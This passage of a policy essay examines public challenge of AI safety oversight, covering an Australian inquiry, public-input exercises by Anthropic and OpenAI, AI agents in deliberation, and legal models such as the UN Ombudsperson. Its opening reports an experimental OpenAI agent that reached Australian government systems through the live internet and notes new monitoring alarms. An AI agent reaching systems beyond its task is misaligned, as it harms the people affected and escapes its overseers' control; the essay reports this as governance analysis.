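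The committee's 12 members came from the governing Labor Party, the opposition Liberals and the independents, so elected representatives from several sides questioned OpenAI. They obtained an apology and a public account, but Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future immediately notify affected organisations, even before it understood everything. He also said the company now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, so its conduct had already begun to change.

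The challenge therefore had some effect, but it was weak at each of the four points. Notice came late and depended on the company, and reasons came 110 days after the event. The committee could question OpenAI and recommend laws, but it could not order the company to change how it trained its models. In October the government was still investigating whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which Kwon said the company would support. OpenAI alone had made the most important decision, to give an experimental agent a task with access to the live internet, and no Australian could have objected beforehand because none knew about it.

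### Are elected bodies enough?

One could conclude from the hearing that the system works and that citizens do not each need a right to challenge OpenAI, because they elect legislators and pay regulators to do it for them. Officials can see classified evidence, hire experts and compare many people's claims, while a single plaintiff sees only her own case. If voters dislike the result, they can elect other legislators. Constant's rich man does not supervise everything his steward does, and Lazar too accepts explanations given to representatives. Relying on representatives also avoids the danger that many separate rights to challenge decisions could stop a regulator from acting quickly in an emergency.

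Representatives can control only what they know about and have legal power over. Just Security illustrates this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it widely. Instead, it gave access to selected operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security calls the decision reasonable, but points out that no government could have stopped Anthropic from choosing otherwise and that another company might do so, which means the public was, in Shue's terms, safe by luck.

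Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and losing staff and customers limits companies' discretion even without a regulator. These pressures worked on OpenAI only after Albanese spoke, because outsiders knew nothing in the preceding weeks. Such pressure may come too late if the first incident is a catastrophe.

The White House's review moves some influence from companies to officials, but the public can see little more of it than of a company's private deliberations. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan's readers that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Suzor (2024) argues in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that even democratic participation, such as votes and deliberative assemblies, works better if people can also contest decisions through other channels, because those processes can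 lead to mistakes or exclude people.

The case for relying on representatives is therefore strongest where a legislature has already required companies to report what they do and has given someone the power to stop them. The EU comes closest, although its standards are vague. In the United States, a few state laws let representatives get reports but do not let them halt a release. In Australia, parliament could call OpenAI to account only because the company had chosen to send an e-mail.

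## What has public participation in AI oversight changed so far?

Australians learned only afterward about the experiment that reached their Medicare portal. In other cases, AI companies and governments have asked for the public's views beforehand. Since 2023 they have run online votes, surveys, calls for comment and at least one national panel chosen by lot. The value of each exercise depends on who took part, what they could decide and what changed because of them. In nearly all of them, participants were consulted, which is the second of the five degrees of say, and the changes were small.

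### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people can read and debate such a list much more easily than the thousands of judgments by paid raters that other training methods rely on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write a constitution in 2023.

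1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. The researchers left out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. They used Polis, an online platform where people can also write statements for one another to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
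3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. They scored these by how widely different groups agreed with them, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on them. They trained a second model in exactly the same way on Anthropic's constitution.

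The score in the fourth step needs some explanation, because it decided what got in. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. The score of a statement is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

If two-thirds of the participants are in group A and the rest are in group B, a statement supported by 95% of group A and 20% of group B has 70% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so this statement would fail. A statement supported by 90% of group A and 85% of group B would score about 0.77 and pass.

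*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants favour govern everybody. The scoring partly answers this objection by preventing a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the software identifies. If 3% of participants, scattered across both groups, need something that everyone else opposes, they will barely affect the score.

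About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Models trained on the two constitutions did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

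Participants had real influence over this one research model. Their statements and votes supplied nearly all of its principles, so they came close to sharing in the decision, the fourth degree of say. But the researchers set the limits. For example, they removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model could not do so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off, the merging and the rewording could have been done differently. They also had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution.

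Selecting for agreement discards divisive statements, and so tends to discard the questions on which a danger threshold depends. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be helpful and should not endanger people. The difficult cases are those in which the two conflict, such as a model that could help find antibiotics and also help make a pathogen. Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs between principles to their model.

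Anthropic treated the exercise as a consultation for its commercial models. It added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts but no public vote.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said in advance that the results would not be binding. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes several of the projects, which relied on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

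In one project, participants read a guide, discussed policies online and ranked one another's statements. A language model then drafted policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement. The organisers chose which drafts went forward, experts refined them, and the participants gave reasons for and against them before voting. Another project, Generative Social Choice, had GPT-4 write new statements that it predicted would win more support than the ones people had written. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A third project used Polis and a language model to draw up an agenda for AI policy, building on a scheme that had brought public opinion into Taiwan's politics.

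These projects produced methods but no decisions about OpenAI's products. In January 2024 the company formed a team to continue the work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the Model Spec, the document describing how the company wants its models to behave.

A larger effort followed in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best reply. For each request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their ranking.

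OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, lists a clarification about political content among the changes OpenAI adopted, and proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica among those it did not adopt.

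The 80% figure compares participants' judgments of sample replies with an OpenAI model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected its interpretation and may have brought it closer to the participants' views. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, so the figure does not show that they approved of OpenAI's rules, and even full agreement would not have given them control over those rules.

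OpenAI consulted the participants, but they had the least influence where safety was most at stake. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, especially those at the platform level. That level includes rules that users cannot override, such as those against giving out dangerous information. OpenAI did not check with the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant, and it listed "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations of a largely automated process.

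In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in methods like collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The 2025 exercise fell short of that aim because participants could only offer opinions, while OpenAI remained in control.

### What governments do with public comments

Governments usually invite anyone to send written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied what became of such comments in three countries that publish them. They listed all respondents and sorted them by how they described themselves. They then examined how each government had advertised the consultation, what it had told people beforehand, and whether it could show that it had used the comments.

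| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advanced models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
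| What the government showed afterwards | That it had sought comments | A final roadmap with the same structure as the draft | A report linking comments to planned measures |

The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 parts, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the announcement, and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones, but the final text did not mark any resulting changes. Australia made the most effort, holding roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants and replying in its report to individual submissions, including an anonymous one.

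Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was truly responsive. Their conclusion is convincing for Colombia, where six days left little time to change anything. It is harsher on Australia, whose government set up a temporary group of experts to help design AI rules after submissions had asked for specialised oversight. The government may already have planned the group, which ran only until September 2024, but a government that answers comments and acts on some of them has done more than acknowledge them. The study also relies mostly on what governments documented. Officials can learn from a comment without saying so, or cite one to support a decision they had already made.

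The paper also criticizes the three governments because less than 1% of their people responded, but that seems the wrong test. If 1% of Americans had commented, the agency would have received more than three million submissions. A few hundred well-chosen people can represent a country better than a million volunteers who already care about the subject, which is the idea behind panels chosen by lot.

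Belgium convened a panel of sixty residents, chosen by lot, in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel met over three weekends, questioned experts and wrote a report on the future of AI in Europe. The Belgian government wanted the report to inform the five-year strategic agenda that EU leaders were preparing.

The residents had more time to think than Polis users, who mostly click on one-sentence statements, but they had no more power. By the time they finished in April, the European Parliament had already passed the AI Act, so the main law on the subject was no longer open to change. The agenda that the leaders adopted in June lists AI among the technologies in which Europe should build up its own capacity, but it contains no reply to the panel.

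### Winning over the losers

Citizens' assemblies also usually have only 50 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so researchers have begun to test whether AI can give more people a similar experience. One benefit they hope to preserve is *losers' consent*, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as fair.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this with 181 people in the United States, who voted on three proposals about work: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a preference for domestic workers. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions. Some first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other people's predicted views and could click on a person to hear recordings of that person's experiences.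 Some did both, and others only voted.

Every participant was then told that all three decisions had gone against them. The researchers had made up these results, and had chosen which people appeared on the chart to match, because they wanted to know how people react to losing.

People who saw the chart trusted the decisions more than those who didn't, a large effect of 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers normally vary). They also felt they understood the decisions better. There was weaker evidence that they were more willing to comply, and their opinions on the proposals did not measurably change. The interview made people feel heard, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have been more bothered by losing.

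This is encouraging for anyone who wants citizens to respect one another after a disagreement. It is also a warning, because people came to trust decisions that nobody had made, through a process in which they had no influence. They did not even reach the first degree of say, because they were given false information about the result. Trust can show that a process treats people well without showing that they had any power, so a security regime could use the same technique to make a fixed decision feel fair.

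One participant in the interview-only group partly recognized the problem. This person would take a favorable vote to mean "they must have listened", but would not feel heard if the vote failed.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

People could also have AI agents represent them in discussions. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this on AI safety questions in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy.

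In the main experiment, 746 Americans each divided an imaginary budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance or consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 when the single system decided.

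Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking in person, as measured by a longer questionnaire, and about half of it on a simpler 10-point scale. People judged the agents' process almost as fair as speaking for themselves. But the experiment included no discussion among people, so those who spoke in person debated with machines. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among people.

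A separate test with simulated people found that an agent's influence depended on more than its argument. In almost 6,000 discussions, agents shifted the result further towards their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave exact figures or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. In a real process, someone with a better model or more aggressive instructions could therefore gain an advantage over a neighbour with equally good reasons. Four out of five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

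People already take part in decisions through representatives. A shareholder who tells a proxy how to vote has voted, and a defendant whose lawyer speaks in court has had a hearing. In such cases the person chose the representative, gave instructions, can find out what the representative said and can replace a bad one. What an AI agent says for a person could qualify as that person's participation if the agent met the same conditions and decision-makers had to count what it said. A system that only predicts what people would want, without asking them, is closer to the night watchman's simulated panel, which gave nobody a say.

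The agents in the experiment fell between these two cases. The participants gave an interview and generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. But they did not choose the agent and could not step in when the discussion took an unexpected turn. One said it felt like having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate, not deliberate for them. They think much of the value of deliberation comes from its effect on participants, who learn, justify themselves to others and sometimes change their minds. The experiment gives this some support, since people revised their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after sending an agent. However, the difference is small, and a person with a job and two children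 may have to choose between an agent and no voice at all. Enríquez and colleagues would rather use AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions among people, which also makes taking part easier.

Lazar and Manuali go further. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could help people find information and hold leaders to account. Errors are one reason for caution. The software that Fulay and colleagues used to predict people's positions from long interviews was right about 82% of the time. At that rate, an agent that relied on such predictions to argue on people's behalf would take the wrong side for almost one person in five.

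Agents might especially appeal to a security regime because they could discuss secrets. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could represent people in debates about private information that companies and governments cannot share. The inspectors in the case of the halted run could show their pathogen tests to a thousand agents without showing them to any citizens. But the regime would be running the agents, and citizens could not check how their agents had argued or whether the inspectors had tampered with them.

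### What people say they want

Surveys show strong support for safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The campaigners' poll on superintelligence found similar attitudes.

In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 55% of American adults said they would like more control over the use of AI in their lives. This is limited evidence that they want self-government, because wanting a consumer choice, such as being able to switch off an AI feature on a phone, is different from wanting a vote on which models a company may train.

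People also expect little from the institutions that would listen to them. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. They also cite an OECD finding that 32% of people in its member countries, which are mostly rich democracies, thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. The record of the consultations in Colombia and the United States suggests that these low expectations are justified.

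Respondents to these polls did not have to choose between safety and a say in oversight, so the polls don't show which they value more. Pollsters could describe two regimes that prevent disasters equally well, one under public control and one run by experts whom nobody can remove, and ask people which they prefer. They could then ask again, describing the publicly controlled regime as slightly less safe. The answers would show whether people want control for its own sake or only as a means to safety.

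People may also care about a danger without wanting to do anything about it. In a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, the campaign research group Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. They were least willing to act after reading about human extinction, which scored 14 on a scale where environmental harm scored 100. If a regime to prevent catastrophe invited everyone to take part, many might not come, leaving the seats to people with a professional interest. This strengthens the case for choosing members by lot and paying them.

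### Legitimacy without power

Critics call it "democracy-washing" when companies ask the public for advice but keep every decision for themselves, a charge close to Arnstein's complaint about tokenism in American cities. Lazar and Manuali mention the charge but prefer to judge the projects on their merits.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits her description quite well. The company chose the participants, questions and sample replies, interpreted the answers, and decided which changes to make. It said that a key goal was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. The one adopted change that LLMBase names was a clarification, which by OpenAI's definition left the existing principles in place. Both rejected proposals it names would have let the models do something new. If an organisation accepts only advice it already agrees with, the public has not limited its power.

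But OpenAI had a reason to reject one of these proposals that did not depend on its own interests. Participants judged replies one at a time, so they could not see that millions of political messages tailored to individual readers could sway an election, even if each one was harmless. They could have considered this danger too if OpenAI had explained it and asked them again, but it did not.

Consultation can also improve decisions without being binding. Anthropic (2023) told policymakers that public input could reveal blind spots in a model's design. The principle on disability is a good example, because Anthropic's staff had written about discrimination in general but had given accessibility less attention than the public did. At OpenAI, a researcher who read the participants' comments found a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated analysis had missed.

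Such exercises also build capacity. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, and OpenAI released its participants' responses to other researchers. Belgian officials now know how to run a panel on AI, and sixty residents know more about it. If a legislature ever gives a public body real authority over AI, there will already be methods to build on.

This reply justifies consultation only as a source of information. Organisers who want to avoid accusations of democracy-washing should not claim that it puts the public in charge. They could say beforehand what participants can and cannot change, publish every recommendation with a reason for accepting or refusing it, and let participants respond. Australia did part of this. These steps would not give people a vote, but they would make it harder for an organisation to take credit for listening when it had changed nothing.

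People have had much more effect on AI where they already had some power. In 2025 local opposition in the United States held up more than $150 billion of planned data-centre construction. Residents used elected councils, planning hearings and petitions, mostly without an invitation from an AI company, and a council member who ignored them could lose the next election. Most were worried about water, noise and electricity bills, but the result still shows that ordinary people can affect a large AI project when somebody with the authority to stop it depends on their votes.

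### How little of this concerns catastrophe

Almost none of this evidence is about catastrophic harm. Anthropic's participants mostly discussed how a chatbot should treat people. OpenAI's participants ranked replies to requests about politics, sex and conspiracy theories. The experiment on losers' consent dealt with wages and hiring, and the Colombian roadmap covered education, industry and ethics. No public body in these exercises set a danger threshold, decided whether to release a dangerous model or stopped a training run.

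The American consultation came closest among the official ones, because it asked about powerful models that anyone could download and modify, including to make weapons. Many of the anonymous commenters argued strongly for keeping such models open. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to watch for dangers but not to restrict the models yet. These commenters got much of what they wanted, but Aaronson and Moreno found no evidence in the agency's report that the comments had influenced it.

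It is hard to know how far the other results carry over. People who agree on how polite a chatbot should be may disagree bitterly about a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic. They may also need weeks of preparation and access to secrets, and none of these exercises provided either. But participants might take more care when the stakes are higher.

The experiment with AI agents did deal with AI safety, including rules for large groups of AI agents that act together. But the participants were dividing imaginary money. The researchers had switched to budgets to produce some disagreement, because when simulated people wrote policies in their own words, their agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers also had to discard 53 of 6,000 simulated discussions because the AI models refused to talk about biological research. Citizens who wanted their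 agents to debate the danger of engineered pathogens would need the agents' makers to allow it.

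## How could a safety regime be opened to challenge and revision without becoming less safe?

Courts and legislatures have sometimes opened an existing security regime to challenge, usually because a lawsuit or a leak forced them to. In terrorism sanctions, the detention of foreign suspects and electronic surveillance, officials act on secret evidence before the people affected can react, as the imagined inspectorate would.

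### Yassin Kadi and the UN list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Member states had to freeze his money, and the European Union did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence, and the UN had no forum that would hear his side.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court ruled that, apart from a few fundamental norms of international law, it could not review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch (2012), EU courts then dismissed every later challenge by people on the list. The European Court of Justice reversed the ruling on 3 September 2008. Its *The Court annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains that EU courts could review EU measures that gave effect to Security Council resolutions, and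 that this one infringed Kadi's fundamental rights. The judges accepted that officials could not have warned him before the freeze, since he might have moved the money, but objected that nobody had given him the reasons afterwards.

The victory changed little at first. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and froze his money again. An EU court annulled the second freeze in 2010, and the UN took him off its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. In 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals against the 2010 ruling. It held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have evidence behind it, and that judges may examine secret evidence to check whether it does.

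### The Ombudsperson

After the 2008 judgment, European governments risked having to disobey either their own court or the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to be taken off the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. A case goes through five steps.

1. *Petition.* The listed person writes to the Ombudsperson, with or without a lawyer.
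2. *Information.* For at least four months, the Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence. Twenty-two agreements or arrangements with governments provide for access to classified material.
3. *Dialogue.* Over the next two to four months, the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in a face-to-face interview.
4. *Report.* The Ombudsperson tells the sanctions committee whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.
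5. *Decision.* If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee disagrees or the case goes to the Security Council for a vote.

The 60-day rule gives the office most of its power. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that any one committee member could originally end a case by disagreeing with her. She said that after the Council changed the rule in 2011, neither the committee nor the Council ever overrode a recommendation to remove a name.

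By 28 March 2025 the process had granted 72 requests, about 69% of the 105 decided, and refused 33, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (Malanjum, 2025). It had removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. Lionel Dumont's petition reached the committee in December 2023, and his name was removed fourteen months later, exactly 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the report.

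The 69% figure can't be read as the error rate for the whole list, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, also explains that the office judges only whether a listing is justified now and does not review the original decision. But governments with strong reasons to fear terrorism accepted the removals, which is some evidence that review need not weaken security.

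Much of the process stayed closed. Since 2024 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the report instead of a summary, but the public cannot read it. Malanjum, a Malaysian judge, worked under a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget, and once postponed an interview because there was no money for travel. He wrote that "full autonomy has not been achieved" and submitted his resignation in March 2025. The office's mandate runs only until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024). People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson and send their requests to a Focal Point instead. The Council strengthened the Focal Point's mandate in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting to Receive Requests* (2024).

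### Lawyers who may see the secrets

Britain lets a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, read secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Sikh activist facing deportation had had no effective way to challenge his detention. In 2004 a special commission freed a Libyan known as M, whom the government had held for sixteen months without charge, after special advocates challenged the secret case against him. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport, something neither suspect could have discovered.

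A special advocate who has read the secret evidence normally cannot discuss the case with the suspect without permission. A man accused of attending a training camp might be able to prove that he was in hospital at the time, but only if he knows the dates. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. In some cases the government dropped an order rather than reveal more.

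The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance used to hear almost exclusively from the government. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the court had ordered a telephone company to hand over records of its customers' calls. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to keep a panel of at least five outside advisers. The judges must normally appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant question of law. In 2018 the advisers argued that the FBI was not keeping the records Congress required of its searches for Americans' communications. The court agreed, an appeals court upheld the main finding, and the FBI changed its procedures.

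The advisers have no client and cannot appeal on their own. They also seldom see routine applications, where the law is settled but the facts may be wrong. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing anyone to argue the other side. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

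These reforms let outsiders challenge how officials applied a rule but gave them no power over the rule itself. Kadi, for example, could dispute his place on the list but had no vote on whether the list should exist.

### Five parts of a more open regime

An AI inspectorate could borrow from all of these reforms and also give those it governs ways to change its rules. One possible design has five parts.

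| Part | Who acts | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | A public assembly chosen by lot, together with national legislatures | Before any case arises, and every few years after that | Decides how much risk is acceptable; experts measure the risk |
| Public advocate | Lawyers and scientists with security clearance, whom the inspectorate does not appoint | As soon as the inspectors halt or clear a model | Sees all the evidence and can appeal in either direction |
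| Tribunal | Judges, with scientists to assist them | Within 7 days of a halt | Confirms, narrows or lifts the halt, or orders one |
| Renewal panel | Members drawn by lot or elected | At day 90, and every 90 days after that | Extends the halt or lets it lapse |
| Amendment | The assembly and the member states | At fixed reviews, or when enough people petition | Changes the limit, replaces the inspectors or closes the regime |

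The Netherlands already separates setting a risk limit from measuring the risk. Since 2017, Dutch flood protection has aimed to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone who lives behind a dike. Politicians chose that number, and engineers calculate how strong each dike must be to meet it. Engineers have centuries of flood records, but estimates of the danger from a new AI model may differ a hundredfold. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, whether the model meets the limit depends on which estimate is used. The public body that sets the limit would therefore also have to decide how to treat disagreement among experts.

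Precise limits matter even more in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers prove an AI system safe before using it. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets it. The proof would be only as good as the specification, and mathematics cannot determine how much risk people should accept. A British research programme that Dalrymple designed included work on how people with different interests could agree on specifications.

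An assembly chosen by lot could make that choice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for data collection. Randomly selected people would hear from various sides, then decide on the wider population's behalf whether to consent to a use of its data, and on what conditions. The proposal is untested, and agreeing to share data is much less serious than accepting a risk of mass death. The assembly would also need binding power. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements by how much authority an organisation gives to a democratic process, from only hearing its advice to letting it decide which questions to take up. Most exercises AI companies have run so far would rank near the bottom.

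The public advocate would have access to secrets, as special advocates do, and would consider the interests of people outside the case, as the American advisers do. Unlike those advisers, the advocate would see routine cases and could appeal decisions, including a decision to clear a model, which hardly anyone can appeal at present.

The tribunal would keep the regime within its mandate. If the inspectors halted a model because it might put office workers out of work, the judges could lift the halt without deciding whether unemployment was a serious problem. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers to AI. It treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. In an AI safety regime, this would be a reason for the tribunal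 and the advocate not to rely on the same AI system as the inspectors, since one hidden fault could mislead all of them. The paper acknowledges that its proposals assume a liberal democracy, so an international regime could not count on every member state to supply independent judges.

A deadline limits emergency power only if someone other than the person holding that power decides whether to renew it. American presidents can renew their own declarations of emergency every year, and they kept one from the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis in force for more than four decades. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs a 60% vote. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) applies a similar idea to cities, which would have to periodically evaluate and recommission the AI systems they use in planning streets.

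However, a dangerous model is still dangerous after a deadline passes. If halts lapsed automatically, a company could restart its run by keeping the renewal panel from meeting. The regime could prevent this by extending a halt by two weeks if the panel failed to vote, while a substitute panel drawn by lot took over.

The power to amend or end the regime has to belong to more than one or two governments. A change could require majorities of both the member states and a worldwide assembly chosen by lot. The assembly would give people in countries without free elections some say independent of their rulers, although those rulers might still pressure assembly members at home.

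### The halted run under the new design

Suppose the inspectors again find that a half-trained model can help a beginner make a deadly pathogen.

On day 0 they stop the run within minutes, as they did under the secret rule, but they save a copy so that training can resume. Within an hour the company receives a notice with the limit the model exceeded, the date the halt ends and instructions for appealing, but not the test questions. The inspectorate also announces that it has halted a run, and the public advocate receives the complete test record.

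By day 7 the tribunal has held a hearing. The company argues that the inspectors used prompts no beginner would think of. The advocate's scientists test this claim by giving untrained volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, and the model leads them through it. The company then offers to remove the model's knowledge of pathogens, but tests on the saved copy show that a little retraining restores it. The tribunal confirms the halt until day 90 and publishes its reasons without the dangerous details. It also tells the inspectors to find out whether the hospital could ask the saved copy its questions about antibiotics inside a secure building.

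On day 90 the renewal panel hears from the inspectors, the company, the hospital and the advocate. The danger is unchanged, so the panel extends the halt. Anyone who thinks the limit itself is too strict can petition the assembly, which can weigh faster medical research against the risk of a pandemic and change the rule for future cases.

The engineers still lose their model, at least for now. But they know who stopped it and why, they have had a fair chance to object, and they can campaign to change the rule. The public is as well protected on day 0 as it was under the secret rule.

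Later on, protection depends on how often the tribunal makes mistakes. Suppose the inspectors order 100 halts a year, 80 of them justified, and the tribunal judges 95% of cases correctly. It will end 19 of the 20 mistaken halts but also release four dangerous models. Now suppose the inspectors can appeal, the halt continues during the appeal, and the appeal judges are equally accurate and make independent errors. The expected number of dangerous releases then falls to 0.2 a year, and about 18 mistaken halts still end. If the advocate's own appeals catch even one dangerous model a year that the inspectors had cleared, the open regime is safer than the closed one.

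### Speed, secrecy, expertise and capture

Critics of open regimes say that decisions about catastrophes must be fast. This is a good reason to let inspectors order a halt first and have it reviewed afterwards, as the judges accepted in Kadi's case. But later review is useless if nobody can undo the decision. Inspectors should therefore have to persuade a judge before they destroy a model or call for an attack on a data centre. A judge could be on call at night, as judges are for urgent search warrants. An appeal against a decision to clear a model for release could also come too late, so the regime would need a short waiting period before release.

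Evidence can also be dangerous to publish. A list of the questions that revealed the model's abilities might help someone repeat its answers. Giving the public, the company and the advocate different amounts of information reduces this danger. AI cases may be easier than terrorism cases because the company already has the dangerous model, whereas telling a terrorism suspect too much can expose an informer. But more people would know the secrets. If each of 20 additional people has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something, the chance of a leak from that group is about 2% per year. The regime would have to keep the group small and give its members access only to what they need.

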